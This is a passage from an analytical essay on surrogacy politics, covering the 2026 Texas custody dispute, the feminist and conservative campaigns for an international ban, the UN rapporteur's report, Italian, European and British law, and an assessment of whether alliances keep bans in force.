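In 2026 abortion opponents found a surrogate whose story could draw public attention as Whitehead's had. McKenna West, a nurse from Alaska, was carrying a child for Nausheen Gilkar and Omar Ahmed, a California couple. In April doctors diagnosed the fetus with hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is severely underdeveloped and the child needs several operations to live. The couple asked West to end the pregnancy, according to *U.S. Supreme Court rules against surrogate in Dallas custody case* (Langford, 2026). West refused, moved to Texas, where abortion is illegal, and asked a court there for custody.

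She said she could not trust the couple to get the child medical care. Their lawyer denied that they had tried to force an abortion and said they had agreed to surgery at once. The boy was born in Dallas on August 12 and had a heart operation in his first week. His parents named him Rumi, and West called him Gabriel.

*Parental rights battle in Dallas could deter surrogacy in Texas* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, represented West, and that the anti-abortion group Live Action worked with her. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, intervened on her side. But courts in Texas and California ruled against her custody claim, and the Texas Supreme Court let the parents take the baby to Los Angeles. On September 22 Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court refused to intervene.

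West lost within six weeks of the birth, whereas Whitehead's case had lasted almost two years and ended with a ruling that the contract was void. Much of the difference comes from the changes that began with *Johnson*. West had no genetic tie to the boy, and judges had established ways to decide who the parents of a gestational surrogate's child are. Scott had predicted that clear rules would prevent most custody disputes. The rules did not prevent this one, but they probably shortened it.

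Surrogates had already gone to court over abortion. In 2016 Melissa Cook, who was carrying triplets in California, refused the intended father's request to abort one of them. She sued for parental rights, with Harold Cassidy as her lawyer, and lost too. Lahl had cited cases like this against the New York bill, and they do show a problem with surrogacy contracts. A couple cannot force a surrogate to have an abortion, but if the contract makes refusal a breach, she may face a large financial claim.

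New York dealt with that problem by giving the decision to the surrogate. Texas law partly does the same, because an agreement may not limit the surrogate's right to protect her own health or the embryo's. West's complaint about abortion is therefore a better reason to control what a contract can demand than to ban surrogacy, unless one thinks that no contract could leave the surrogate free to decide. Her accusation that the agency failed to provide a lawyer who would negotiate properly for her also supports regulation.

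### The new campaign for restrictions

Scott wrote in 2009 that no interest group had recently tried to use a new case to build support for restrictions, but that has changed. Luthra reports that anti-abortion activists and legislators in Texas want to limit surrogacy or even outlaw it. In *Texas moms want lawmakers to preserve surrogacy* (Ma, 2026), state legislators complain of both the needless destruction of embryos and surrogates' loss of bodily autonomy. The state Senate's health committee invited only one advocacy group to speak at a hearing in July, the Center for Bioethics and Culture, which wants a worldwide ban.

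National conservative organisations have also taken up surrogacy. The liberal watchdog Media Matters reports in *Project 2025 leader The Heritage Foundation is on an anti-surrogacy crusade* that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has published several articles against the practice. Conservatives now often raise the coercion objection. *The Logical End of ‘Reproductive Freedom’*, an article from the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, describes a "tremendous power imbalance" between rich parents and the often poor women they hire, which closely resembles the arguments of Roberts and Pollitt.

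But conservatives disagree about how far to restrict surrogacy, because gestational surrogacy depends on IVF, which many Republicans accept or have used. Less than three weeks after the Alabama ruling, the state's Republican legislature passed a law to protect clinics from lawsuits, and Donald Trump, then running for president, declared his support for IVF. When a campaign condemns surrogacy because clinics destroy embryos, Republican voters who accept IVF have reason to fear that it will be restricted next.

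Conservatives are also divided over gay parents. Some activists, such as the Minnesota Family Council, have opposed surrogacy partly because it lets two men have a child. But Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, is married to a man and has two children through surrogacy. In 2016, Louisiana's legislators handled the disagreement by allowing surrogacy only for a married man and woman who use their own egg and sperm and pay no fee. The law helps some infertile couples but excludes all gay men, so a feminist who supports gay rights would find it hard to defend.

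The Texas Republican Party's 2026 platform instead calls for a ban on commercial surrogacy and IVF for foreign nationals. This makes little sense as a way to protect surrogates, but it is workable as a compromise among Republicans. Those who oppose all surrogacy can treat it as a start, and those who support IVF can vote for it without restricting American couples. It is uncertain whether the legislature will go further in 2027. Texan mothers and surrogates who spoke to Ma wanted better contracts and regulation of the agencies, and warned against severe limits.

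Christine Andresen, a surrogacy lawyer in Austin, asked how much power the state should have "over our private families". Many conservatives ask the same question about schools and medical care, so supporters of surrogacy in Texas may do better by appealing to parental rights than by using arguments about reproductive choice, which worked in Michigan.

### Whether feminists have joined

*The ethics of surrogacy*, a May 2026 commentary in the Washington Examiner, said the political right and the feminist left were finding common ground on surrogacy. Some feminists have worked with conservatives. When Stop Surrogacy Now began in 2015, it represented 16 organisations and more than 100 individuals from 18 countries, with varied views on abortion, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group. In 2019, Gloria Steinem, Sonia Ossorio and Deborah Glick defended New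 York's ban on commercial surrogacy.

In the Texas campaign, the organisations that publicly took up West's case were conservative or anti-abortion, and no major women's organisation appears to have joined them. The campaign still uses the feminist argument. Kirstin Wallace of the Center for Bioethics and Culture told Ma that surrogates are at too great a disadvantage to consent properly, and called surrogacy "the renting of another human's body". But in Texas this argument is made alongside complaints about destroyed embryos, which the New York feminists did not have to endorse.

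The difference in abortion law probably matters most. New York's feminists could help keep a surrogacy ban without much fear for abortion rights, because Democrats controlled the legislature and had strengthened those rights earlier in 2019. In Texas, abortion is already illegal, and the people proposing to restrict surrogacy are often those who banned abortion. A women's organisation that joined them would have little influence over the bill and would struggle to justify the alliance to its members.

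Feminists could defend West's refusal to end the pregnancy without taking her side on custody. Anyone who supports abortion rights can agree that nobody should have been able to make her end it, and Pollitt's argument that no man should control a woman's pregnancy would support her on that point. Whether she should then have had custody of a child whose two genetic parents were looking after him is a separate question.

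## Separate campaigns for the same ban in Europe and at the United Nations

Many European feminists kept campaigning against surrogacy after American women's groups had turned to other issues, but they often refuse to campaign alongside religious conservatives. In 2021 both sides protested against a fair in Paris that promoted surrogacy. Most of the feminist groups stood a few metres away from La Manif pour Tous, which had led the mass demonstrations against same-sex marriage in France, according to National Catholic Register's *How Extreme Progressivism Is Fostering Feminists’ Unlikely Alliances With Christians and Conservatives*. The two sides also have separate international organisations, each with its own draft treaty to ban surrogacy worldwide.

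### Two coalitions and two draft treaties

The feminist organisation is the International Coalition for the Abolition of Surrogate Motherhood, known as ICASM in English and CIAMS in French. Its co-president, Devillers (2021), told a German audience in *Online discussion on surrogacy* that it grew out of a conference in Paris in 2016. Four organisations founded it two years later, and by January 2021 it had 36 members in 11 countries. About 250 feminist organisations and 2,100 individuals had backed its draft treaty.

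ICASM's statutes commit it to legal abortion and contraception, and to equality between heterosexual and homosexual people. An anti-abortion group could hardly accept those terms, so ICASM does not need a separate rule to exclude religious conservatives.

Conservatives were organising at the same time. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), Caroline Roux of VITA International presented it with a petition of more than 100,000 signatures in March 2016. She asked the assembly to condemn all surrogacy. In *Casablanca declaration for the abolition of gestational surrogacy*, Alliance VITA, a French group that opposes abortion, later welcomed a new initiative.

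One hundred lawyers, doctors, psychologists and other experts of 75 nationalities signed that declaration in Casablanca on March 3, 2023. BioEdge's *Experts from 75 countries call for the abolition of surrogacy* reports that the organisers chose Morocco because it bans surrogacy completely. The signatories asked governments to prohibit paid and unpaid surrogacy, void the contracts and punish brokers and clients. They also wanted governments to prosecute citizens who go abroad for surrogacy, according to The New American's *International “Declaration of Casablanca” to Outlaw Surrogacy*.

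Most of the people who started the Casablanca Declaration are committed Christians. One of the organisers was Katy Faust, an American opponent of same-sex marriage. But the spokeswoman, Olivia Maurel, is an atheist and a feminist who was born to a surrogate in Kentucky in 1991. When she met Pope Francis in April 2024, she told him that she disagreed with 95 percent of Catholic teaching. Maurel helps the campaign in much the same way that Kathleen Sloan helped Minnesota's bishops.

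| | ICASM | Casablanca Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Four organisations, 2018 | 100 individual signatories, 2023 |
| Leadership | Feminist activists | Mostly committed Christians, with an atheist feminist as spokeswoman |
| Demand | A treaty against paid and unpaid surrogacy | The same |
| Abortion | Supports legal access | Not part of its case |
| Same-sex couples | Supports equality | Not part of its case |

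The two campaigns use similar arguments. The Casablanca Declaration's *Submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission* (2025) cites treaties on discrimination against women, trafficking and the sale of children, and calls surrogacy a form of violence against women, as Devillers had. Neither relies on marriage or the embryo's right to life.

Neither organisation names its donors in these documents, so it is unclear who pays for this work. The Casablanca Declaration says its experts have no financial interest in abolition, unlike the clinics and lawyers that profit from surrogacy. That may be true, but it does not show who funded the declaration's conferences.

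The two campaigns stay apart mainly because of abortion. Ana-Luana Stoicea-Deram, another co-president of ICASM, told the National Catholic Register that feminists who work with Christian or conservative groups "are often harshly attacked by their peers". Other feminists assume these women will end up opposing abortion, an assumption she called "false most of the time". Speaking for herself and not for ICASM, she was open to dialogue with the other side.

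Some feminists have accepted that drawback. The Swedish writer Kajsa Ekis Ekman has spoken at many Christian conferences and considers Christians some of the best activists against trafficking in women. The Register attributes these friendships partly to disputes over transgender rights, which led progressive groups to exclude Ekman and others from events. Those disputes gave some feminists a second cause in common with conservatives but probably also gave others another reason to avoid working with them.

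The campaigns work separately even when they have the same target. Since 2010 the Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body, has been studying how countries might recognise the parents of children born through surrogacy abroad. Opponents fear that a treaty on this would make surrogacy respectable. *Surrogate Motherhood*, from the European Institute of Bioethics, describes how both campaigns prepared for a meeting of the Hague working group in April 2024. The Casablanca Declaration held a conference in Rome a few days beforehand, while ICASM published its own open letter and helped organise a feminist seminar in Brussels.

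This duplication wastes some effort but does little other harm, because a government can use either draft treaty. The Casablanca Declaration lets any state or organisation use its text without asking permission. A left-wing government could propose the text, though it would have to explain to feminists at home where it came from.

### The Alsalem report

In 2025 the campaigns gained a report that both could cite without signing anything together. In *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls*, dated July 14, Alsalem (2025) asked governments to work towards "eradicating surrogacy in all its forms" and to adopt a binding treaty against it. Reem Alsalem is the UN's Special Rapporteur on violence against women and girls, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council. Her recommendations are not binding. AAP's *Move towards global consensus guidelines on surrogacy*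 attributes them to the United Nations as a whole, but she does not speak for its member states.

Alsalem received about 120 submissions and consulted 78 people, including surrogates, intended parents, doctors and agencies. In her footnotes, she cites groups that would not appear together in public. She cites the Casablanca Declaration when discussing slavery, ICASM on mistreatment by doctors, and the Heritage Foundation and ADF International on the sale of children. She also cites the Swedish Women's Lobby and a French lesbian feminist group.

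She recommends that national laws follow the Nordic model, which Sweden introduced for prostitution in 1999. It punishes people who buy sex but not those who sell it. Applied to surrogacy, it would punish intended parents, clinics and agencies but not surrogates, who would get help to leave the trade. The surrogate would be the legal mother, and anyone who wanted to take over her parental rights would have to adopt the child after the birth.

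Alsalem's best evidence concerns physical health. She cites a large 2024 cohort study, which found that surrogates had more severe complications than other mothers. She also documents serious crimes, such as the confinement of at least 100 women in Georgia whom traffickers reportedly forced to give up eggs. But those acts are already illegal, and they are a reason for better policing whether or not a country bans surrogacy.

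Her evidence on psychological harm is weaker. She reports that a study of 50 women in India found higher rates of depression among surrogates. In other research, 35 percent of surrogates had difficulty giving up the baby and 39 percent had negative feelings about their decision. Yet she cites "methodological concerns" she does not describe to dismiss a British study that found no change in surrogates' well-being after ten years. She also faults the best-known study of the children for its small sample, but does not apply that standard to the Indian study.

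Alsalem's demand depends most on her claim that regulation cannot solve these problems. Amnesty International and other organisations had told her that regulation could reduce harm, and La Strada International, an anti-trafficking network, had argued that it could reduce trafficking. She replies in one sentence that the evidence does not support them, and her only source is a submission from an Israeli group of sex-trade survivors. A government choosing between a ban and regulation needs more evidence than this, though a reader who already thinks that surrogacy degrades women may not.

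IPS's *New Report Investigates Violence Against Women and Girls Through Surrogacy* (2025) reports that critics also warned a blanket ban could hurt the women it is meant to protect. In Cambodia, for example, the trade went underground after the government prohibited commercial surrogacy, and in July 2018 the police arrested 32 pregnant surrogates. Alsalem herself condemns Cambodia for reportedly making detained women give birth in handcuffs. Her Nordic model would spare surrogates from arrest, but a woman in an illegal arrangement would still struggle to find an independent lawyer or a reputable clinic.

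Religious conservatives welcomed the report. Alsalem presented it to the General Assembly on October 10. Two days earlier, she and ADF International both spoke at an event that the Italian government hosted in New York. In *UN Expert Calls to Globally Prohibit Surrogacy in Landmark Report* (2025), ADF International applauded her call for a ban. Maurel had already joined a panel that the Holy See sponsored at the UN in March 2024. Bernard Garcia-Larrain, who represents the Casablanca Declaration, promoted the text at an event held by the Holy See Mission.

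Feminists used the report separately. In November 2025, ICASM and another feminist organisation, the Women's Platform for Action International (WoPAI), cited it in their *Letter to the Member States of the Hague Conference* (2025) as a reason to suspend the conference's work on parentage. They complained that the conference had listened to clinics and intended parents but not to surrogates or women's groups.

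Alsalem's demands do not fully match those of her religious supporters. She would let the biological father's partner adopt the child if a court thought this best, and she does not require that partner to be a woman. Conservatives who oppose surrogacy because it lets two men raise a child would have reason to object. She describes pressuring a surrogate to have an abortion as violence against her, a view that both supporters and opponents of legal abortion can accept.

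Governments have not begun to negotiate her treaty. Some governments opposed even the moratorium that Italy and Chile proposed in June 2026. AAP reports that four large fertility societies are drafting international guidelines for surrogacy. Doctors may therefore agree on rules before governments agree on a ban.

### Italy prosecutes its citizens for surrogacy abroad

Italy's family minister, Eugenia Roccella, said at the event in New York that "surrogacy should not be prohibited only domestically" (Catholic News Agency, 2025). Her government had already barred its own citizens from using surrogacy abroad. Roccella had campaigned for legal abortion as a feminist in the 1970s before she moved to the right.

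Italy's 2004 surrogacy ban did not stop couples from hiring surrogates in countries such as the United States and Ukraine. On October 16, 2024, the Senate voted 84 to 58 for a bill from Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition to make Italians liable at home for surrogacy abroad. The new law applies the penalties already in force for surrogacy in Italy.

Politicians said the Italian law made surrogacy a "universal crime", and Alsalem repeats the phrase. The phrase is misleading because the law applies only to Italian citizens, so an American couple who hire a surrogate in California commit no offence in Italy.

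The law follows naturally from a feminist argument. Three years earlier, Devillers had said that surrogacy abroad cancels out national bans, and asked why countries that forbid the practice to protect women should tolerate it elsewhere. If surrogacy is violence against women, an Italian couple does as much wrong by hiring a surrogate in Kyiv as in Rome. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to want a law like Meloni's, whatever they think of her government.

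In 2023, according to the Register, 500 leading figures on the Italian left signed a petition against surrogacy, but the main centre-left parties voted against the bill. A person can want to forbid surrogacy and still think it wrong to prosecute parents who are already raising a child, because the child would suffer if they went to prison or had to pay a fine of at least €600,000. Opponents also distrusted the bill's sponsors. In early 2023 Meloni's government had told Milan to stop registering both members of same-sex couples as parents.

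Gay-rights organisations also disagreed with one another. ArciLesbica, a national lesbian association, opposes surrogacy. Famiglie Arcobaleno, which represents same-sex parents, fought the bill as an attack on their families. The law applies equally to all couples, but two men who come home with a baby are easier to prosecute because, unlike a man and a woman, they cannot let people assume that one of them gave birth. This makes it harder for a feminist who supports gay rights to defend the law, even if she agrees with its purpose.

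Enforcement will be difficult. Prosecutors need evidence from clinics in places where surrogacy is legal, and Alsalem acknowledges that countries may not cooperate when only one of them treats the act as a crime. The Italian law also departs from her model by punishing anyone who carries out surrogacy, with no exemption for the surrogate. The law may mainly deter couples from travelling, which would satisfy its supporters but would be hard to measure.

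### Spain, France and Sweden

In Spain the left leads the opposition to surrogacy. A 2006 law makes surrogacy contracts void, and a 2023 law from the Socialist-led government widened access to abortion and described surrogacy as violence against women. Spanish feminists can therefore oppose surrogacy by supporting a law that also protects abortion rights. In December 2024 the Supreme Court refused to recognise a foreign surrogacy judgment, holding that the contracts treat the surrogate and the child as "mere objects", a phrase that either campaign could use.

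France has refused to recognise surrogacy contracts since 1994, but its courts are more willing than Spain's to accept the results of surrogacy abroad. In October 2024 France's highest court upheld the recognition of an American surrogacy order. Alliance VITA complains that successive French governments have promised international action against surrogacy but have not delivered it. French Catholics are also divided. Stoicea-Deram told the Register that the daily La Croix and the Jesuit journal Études have helped to normalise surrogacy.

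A Swedish government inquiry advised in 2016 against allowing either paid or unpaid surrogacy. Sweden has no large religious right, and secular feminists such as Ekman and the Swedish Women's Lobby have led the opposition. However, ICASM and WoPAI asked why Sweden and Spain, which they count among the countries that prohibit surrogacy, had sent the Hague Conference experts who favour it.

### Britain puts off reform

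British opponents have had the easier task of keeping an existing law. In 2023 the Law Commissions, official bodies that advise on legal reform, proposed making the intended parents the child's legal parents at birth. The intended parents and the surrogate would first need screening, counselling and independent legal advice, and a non-profit organisation would oversee the arrangement. The surrogate could withdraw her consent. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that commercial surrogacy would stay illegal, though the rules on expenses would become clearer.

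The Independent reported that the Conservative government of the time postponed the proposals and that the campaign group Surrogacy Concern welcomed the delay. The Labour government that followed also postponed them. On April 10, 2025, a health minister, Baroness Merron, wrote to the Law Commission that the government could not make surrogacy reform a priority.

Adam Frisby argued in his petition, *Change surrogacy law to recognise intended parents from birth* (2026), that families should not need months of court proceedings and visits from social workers. About 113,000 people signed it, and the House of Commons debated it on September 7, 2026. The health minister Diana Johnson said there was too little parliamentary time to introduce a bill immediately. She did not defend the current law on principle, and said she had heard the calls for change "loud and clear".

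Today's Family Lawyer's *Government rules out bringing forward surrogacy reforms after petition triggers debate* shows that Labour and Conservative MPs both opposed the petition. Rebecca Smith, a Conservative, said the court process protects surrogates and children, and that demand from rich countries puts the greatest physical risks on the poorest women. Tracy Gilbert, from Labour, asked whether a surrogate's choice is ever free when the intended parents are much wealthier. Jonathan Hinder, also from Labour, called the petition's language "the commodification of women's bodies". He claimed that many surrogates deeply regret their role, but had no data when another MP asked for it.

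The figures cited in this dispute can be unreliable. In the debate, Gilbert referred to estimates that the international industry would be worth more than $200 billion by 2032. The Casablanca Declaration gives $129 billion for the same year, and Alsalem gives just under $100 billion for 2033. The number of British cases is also uncertain. Josh Newbury, a Labour MP, spoke of almost 1,000 births in 2025, while the Nuffield Council puts the usual number at about 500 a year.

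Evangelicals Now's *Surrogacy reform calls are rebuffed amid ethical concerns* (2026) attributes the outcome partly to MPs' moral objections. The government's only stated reason was lack of time. A lawyer writing in the Law Gazette had already found that excuse unconvincing, since the Law Commissions had drafted a bill ready for debate. Both explanations are probably partly right. Ministers find time for bills they care about, but have less reason to do so for one that would divide their own MPs and benefit a few hundred families a year.

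Frisby and his partner had asked for a change in who counts as a parent, and felt that MPs had instead debated whether surrogacy should exist. They have ended their campaign for now, according to *Gay dads speak out after minister rules against immediate surrogacy law reform* (Sugg, 2026). Steve Yemm, a Labour MP, suggested making the court orders quicker while leaving the surrogate as the legal mother at birth. That would address much of the couple's complaint about delay, and most opponents of surrogacy could accept it.

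### Why these bans have lasted longer than the American ones

The age of the laws explains little about why some lasted and others were repealed. Britain's 1985 act is older than any of the American bans, but Italy's 2004 law is younger than those that New York and Michigan have since repealed. An early ban may still help a law last by preventing the growth of an industry that would oppose it. Britain outlawed commercial brokers before they were well established, so it has no domestic equivalent of the American agencies that lobbied to legalize surrogacy contracts.

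Public health systems may have a similar effect, since a clinic that depends on public money has less to gain from a new private trade. But Israel, which has universal public health insurance, allows paid surrogacy, and Greece legalised surrogacy in 2002. Devillers, who wants a ban everywhere, also described strong pressure to relax the law in nearly every European country.

Differences over abortion probably matter more. Unlike a women's organisation in Texas, a Labour MP or a Spanish Socialist can oppose surrogacy without working with politicians who have banned abortion. Stoicea-Deram's account shows that fear for abortion rights still affects European activists, but this fear has mostly led feminists there to form their own organisations. In the United States, it may have helped to drive feminists out of the debate.

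As a result, opposition to surrogacy in Europe comes from both left and right. A left-wing government supports Spain's restrictions and a right-wing one supports Italy's, while in Britain governments of both main parties have declined to loosen the law. A change of government led to the end of Michigan's ban, but this is less likely to happen where both sides include people who want to keep the law.

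Europeans with enough money can also avoid the bans by going abroad. About half of British applications for legal parenthood after surrogacy involve a surrogate abroad, according to the Nuffield Council, and no court has refused one because of the amount paid. Access to surrogacy abroad probably relieves some of the pressure for repeal, but it also turns some parents into campaigners. Frisby went to Connecticut to have his daughter, as Brad Hoylman had gone to California before he sponsored New York's repeal. Italy has now tried to stop people from going abroad for surrogacy, which gives Italians who want a child this way more reason than other Europeans to fight the ban at home.

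## Judging whether the alliance is what keeps a ban in force

How long a ban lasts is a poor guide to whether an alliance is keeping it in force. European feminists and religious conservatives mostly oppose surrogacy separately, and most of the bans they support have lasted. In New York, the two groups defended the ban together in 2019, and the legislature repealed most of it the next year. Michigan's ban had few feminist defenders by the end, but it lasted almost 37 years, compared with about 28 for New York's. It is more useful to separate the ways an alliance can help a ban, and then ask what else could have had the same result.

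### Three effects of an alliance

An alliance can help pass a ban, prevent its repeal, or make it respectable in more than one party, and each effect leaves different evidence.

One way to judge whether an alliance passed a law is to subtract the votes that one partner brought and see whether the law would still have passed. The House's 2001 cloning ban would have passed without the left's votes. New York's 1992 ban passed the Senate unanimously, so no single partner decided that vote. In the Assembly, where a bill needs 76 of 150 votes, the ban got 104, so the women's groups were decisive only if at least 29 of those members would otherwise have withheld their votes. That is possible in a chamber that Democrats controlled, but Scott offers no evidence of it. The case that the alliance stopped the regulatory bill in 1987 is stronger.

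Joslin (2020), in *Surrogacy and the Politics of Pregnancy*, gives feminists more credit, attributing the early bans partly to their "active and persuasive involvement". She drafted the 2017 version of the Uniform Parentage Act and supports legal surrogacy, so she has no obvious reason to flatter the bans' supporters. But some legislatures, such as Nebraska's, seem not to have needed persuading.

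We can see whether an alliance stops a repeal only when somebody seriously attempts one. The best American example is New York in 2019. Democrats were leading the legislature for the first time in nearly a decade, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Surrogate pregnancy battle pits progressives against feminists*. The governor wanted the repeal, and WORLD's *Unlikely allies give New York women a boost* reports that the Senate passed it by 40 votes to 21. A bill with that much support would normally have a good chance in the other chamber. It stalled there because a few Democratic women had doubts, so the alliance probably did delay the repeal, but by less than a year.

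The alliance may also have discouraged earlier attempts to lift the ban. A legislator who expects both the Church and NOW to object may never introduce a bill, and voting records would not show this. Evidence would have to come from interviews, or from drafts that sponsors dropped after consulting colleagues. Without such evidence, the alliance should not be credited for all the years after 1992 in which no one tried to lift the ban.

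The effect of respectability is easiest to see when a different party takes power. *After Enactment* (2010), by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme when its partisan make-up was very different from that of the Congress that created the programme. A ban with defenders in both parties should be safer from such changes, as the contrast between Britain and Michigan suggests.

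### Other reasons a ban might last

A ban may last because few people want what it forbids. If so, pressure for repeal should grow with demand, and in American surrogacy it has. Axios' *More families turn to surrogacy, navigating uneven state laws* (2026) reports that clinics recorded more than 11,500 gestational surrogacy cycles in 2023, nearly seven times as many as in 2004. Massachusetts, Michigan and Illinois adopted new surrogacy rules in 2025, and Oregon and Hawaii followed in 2026, according to Axios' *Surrogacy laws are all over the map* (2026). But people who want surrogacy may not press for repeal if they can get it elsewhere. For years, New Yorkers who could afford it hired surrogates in other states while the ban at home stayed in place.

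A ban may also last because the industry opposing it is weak. Surrogacy brokers hardly took part in New York's debate in 1992. The biotechnology companies that fought the 1998 cloning bill were much better organised. The Center for Public Integrity's *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* (2001) found that their trade association spent more than $1.6 million on lobbying between July 1997 and December 1998, with cloning among its main concerns. Richard Doerflinger, who worked for the Catholic bishops, said his side could never spend as much. If the industry's weakness keeps bans in force, they should fall after companies organise, whoever defends them. This test is difficult to interpret because legal surrogacy also creates agencies, so a strong industry may be a result of permissive laws as well as a cause.

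A ban can stay in force through inertia even if nobody is defending it. Holman, Mahoney and Hurler (2022), in *Let's Work Together*, point out that most bills in state legislatures fail and few reach a floor vote. A repeal bill that dies in committee is therefore weak evidence of a strong alliance. WORLD reported in 2019 that Indiana and Arizona still had laws voiding surrogacy contracts, three decades after passing them and long after most women's groups had left the issue. Inertia favored California's ban on paying for research eggs even more, because that ban came back automatically in 2024.

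One partner might also be strong enough alone. This is testable in conservative states, where religious groups have influence and feminists have little. In 2014, Kansas Senator Mary Pilcher-Cook proposed a $10,000 fine and up to a year in jail for anyone who took part in a surrogacy contract. Williams (2014) recounts in *Worlds, and Wombs, Collide in Kansas Bill Criminalizing Surrogate Pregnancy Contracts* that the effort quickly collapsed, with opponents of abortion on both sides. A Republican bill in South Dakota, described in Route Fifty's *In Two States, Debates Over the Ethics of Paid Surrogacy* (2020), would have made commercial surrogacy contracts a misdemeanour, but it did not become law either.

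Conservatives have done better at stopping permissive bills. Republican governors vetoed such bills in Louisiana, Minnesota and New Jersey, "sometimes with urging from women's groups", according to Reason's *As Attention to Surrogacy Surges*. Minnesota allows a rough comparison, because conservatives stopped a bill there in 2008 without a feminist partner and helped stop two more in 2014 with one. The alliance may have mattered more in 2014, since by then the governor was a Democrat and conservatives could not count on a veto.

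Joslin found that every state to pass a comprehensive surrogacy law since the mid-1990s had permitted at least some surrogacy. Louisiana's narrow 2016 law came closest to an exception. So religious conservatives have sometimes blocked or narrowed legal surrogacy, but they did not win a complete new ban in any state in this period.

### Applying the tests to cloning and surrogacy

The absence of reproductive cloning may also be due to the technology being unsafe. Canada made reproductive cloning a crime in 2004 and the United States has no federal ban, yet nobody is known to have produced a cloned child in either country. The Canadian ban may deter somebody, but the comparison gives no sign that the ban, let alone an alliance, has made a difference so far.

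Demand was also very small. In the years after Dolly, the Raelians, a UFO religion, said that fifty women had volunteered to carry cloned embryos, and the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would open cloning clinics. Neither had the support of scientists, patients' groups or companies. The biotechnology industry said it opposed cloning babies but argued that the Food and Drug Administration could prevent it without a new law. State bans on reproductive cloning therefore need little defence, and their survival is poor evidence that any coalition is effective.

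This would change if cloning became safe enough for a clinic to offer. The Food and Drug Administration bases its claim of authority on safety, and in 1998 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, acknowledged that this did not settle whether cloning should be prohibited altogether. If cloning were safe, some infertile couples would have a reason to seek repeal, and clinics would have a service to sell. Until then, no one can tell whether the Church and left-wing critics of biotechnology could keep a ban on reproductive cloning in force.

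Surrogacy has already reached that point, with a working market and parents who campaign for it. Low demand, a disorganised industry and inertia could explain why New York's ban survived the 1990s. By 2019 demand had grown, the industry had organised and the governor was pushing for repeal, so the alliance is the most likely reason the ban survived that year. The same alliance lost in 2020, when the governor put the repeal into the budget.

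### What larger studies have found

In *Pathways to Parenthood*, Kirkpatrick (2012) scored all 50 states' court rulings and statutes on surrogacy by how permissive they were. She used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each of several factors relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. Her eleven factors included the rates of Catholics and evangelicals, the share of women in the legislature and the number of fertility clinics. Together they accounted for about a third of the variation in surrogacy statutes.

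Neither the share of Catholics in a state nor the share of women in its legislature had a statistically significant relationship with its statutes. States with more evangelicals had more permissive laws, and states with more clinics had more restrictive ones. Kirkpatrick had expected the opposite in both cases. She suggests that evangelicals may dislike government interference or favour business, which would help explain the quarrel among abortion opponents in Kansas. She thinks legislators in states with many clinics may have faced more disputes that called for rules.

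These results are tentative, because chance would produce results as strong as those for evangelicals and clinics 8 to 10 percent of the time if no real relationship existed. With eleven factors, about one should look this strong by chance. The number of clinics may also partly reflect a state's population, and New York was a large state with a ban. The main limitation for judging alliances is that Kirkpatrick did not measure whether religious and women's groups worked together. She also compared the laws in force at one time, so her results cannot show how long each law would last.

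By contrast, Greentree, Lombard and Morris (2011) found in *A Comparative Analysis of the Determinants of State Reproductive Healthcare Policies* that the share of women in the legislature was the strongest predictor of how restrictive a state was on reproductive healthcare in general. The two studies are compatible if women legislators agree more about abortion and contraception than about surrogacy. In New York in 2019, women were on both sides of the repeal. Amy Paulin sponsored it in the Assembly and Deborah Glick opposed it, so a count of women legislators wouldn't capture the disagreement that decided the bill.

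In an appendix to her book on New York and California, Markens compares several states to see how a sponsor's sex and position on abortion relate to a surrogacy bill's success. These traits might matter because a supporter of abortion rights, such as Helene Weinstein, who sponsored New York's ban, could reassure colleagues who would distrust the same bill from an opponent of abortion.

But even a strong link between sponsors and success would be hard to interpret, because party leaders may choose such a sponsor for a bill they already expect to pass. Researchers also have to count bans separately from bills that permit surrogacy, because a sponsor who helps a permissive bill is working against the alliance. Researchers can't tell from a bill's passage whether the law will survive a later repeal attempt.

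Research on other subjects gives some reason to think that a coalition's membership matters. In *Coalitions that Clash*, Basseches, Rubinstein and Kulaga (2021) compared a market-oriented coalition and a justice-oriented one that both sought to shape California's climate policy. They argue that the coalitions' make-up is the key to why one was more successful. Both belonged to the environmental movement, however, so the study is only indirect evidence about partners who disagree on most things.

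The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s and 1990s to explain policy change over a decade or more. They define a coalition as people who share basic beliefs about a policy and coordinate their work over time. They predict that the core of a policy will rarely change while the coalition that introduced it stays in power, unless a higher level of government imposes the change. The religious conservatives and feminists who backed New York's ban shared a demand but not the beliefs behind it, and they did little together between 1992 and 2019. By this definition they were hardly a coalition for most of the time the ban was in force, so inertia is a better explanation than the alliance for why it lasted.

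### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Scope | Form of cooperation | Organised opposition | Link to abortion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1987–92 | Paid surrogacy | Parallel lobbying | Weak | Weak | Ban passed |
| Congress, 2001–03 | All human cloning | Parallel work | Strong | Strong | Passed the House twice, no Senate vote |
| California, 2006 | Payment for research eggs | Shared campaign for a moratorium, bipartisan bill | Weak at first, strong by 2013 | Moderate | Ban passed, later suspended, now back in force |
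| Minnesota, 2014 | Stopping bills for paid surrogacy | Joint lobbying | Moderate | Weak | Bills defeated |
| New York, 2019–20 | Keeping the 1992 ban | Organised coalition | Strong | Weak | Delayed repeal by a year |
| Michigan, 2023–24 | Keeping a ban on paid and unpaid surrogacy | Mainly conservatives | Strong | Strong | Ban repealed |
| Italy, 2024 | Surrogacy abroad, paid or unpaid | Right-wing government, separate feminist support | Strong | Weak | Law passed |
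| Britain, 2023–26 | Keeping the limits on surrogacy | Opponents in both main parties | Weak | Weak | Reform postponed |
| United Nations, 2025–26 | All surrogacy | Separate campaigns | Some governments | Left out of both draft treaties | No treaty talks |
| Texas, 2026 | Surrogacy for foreign nationals | Mainly conservatives | Moderate | Strong | Undecided |

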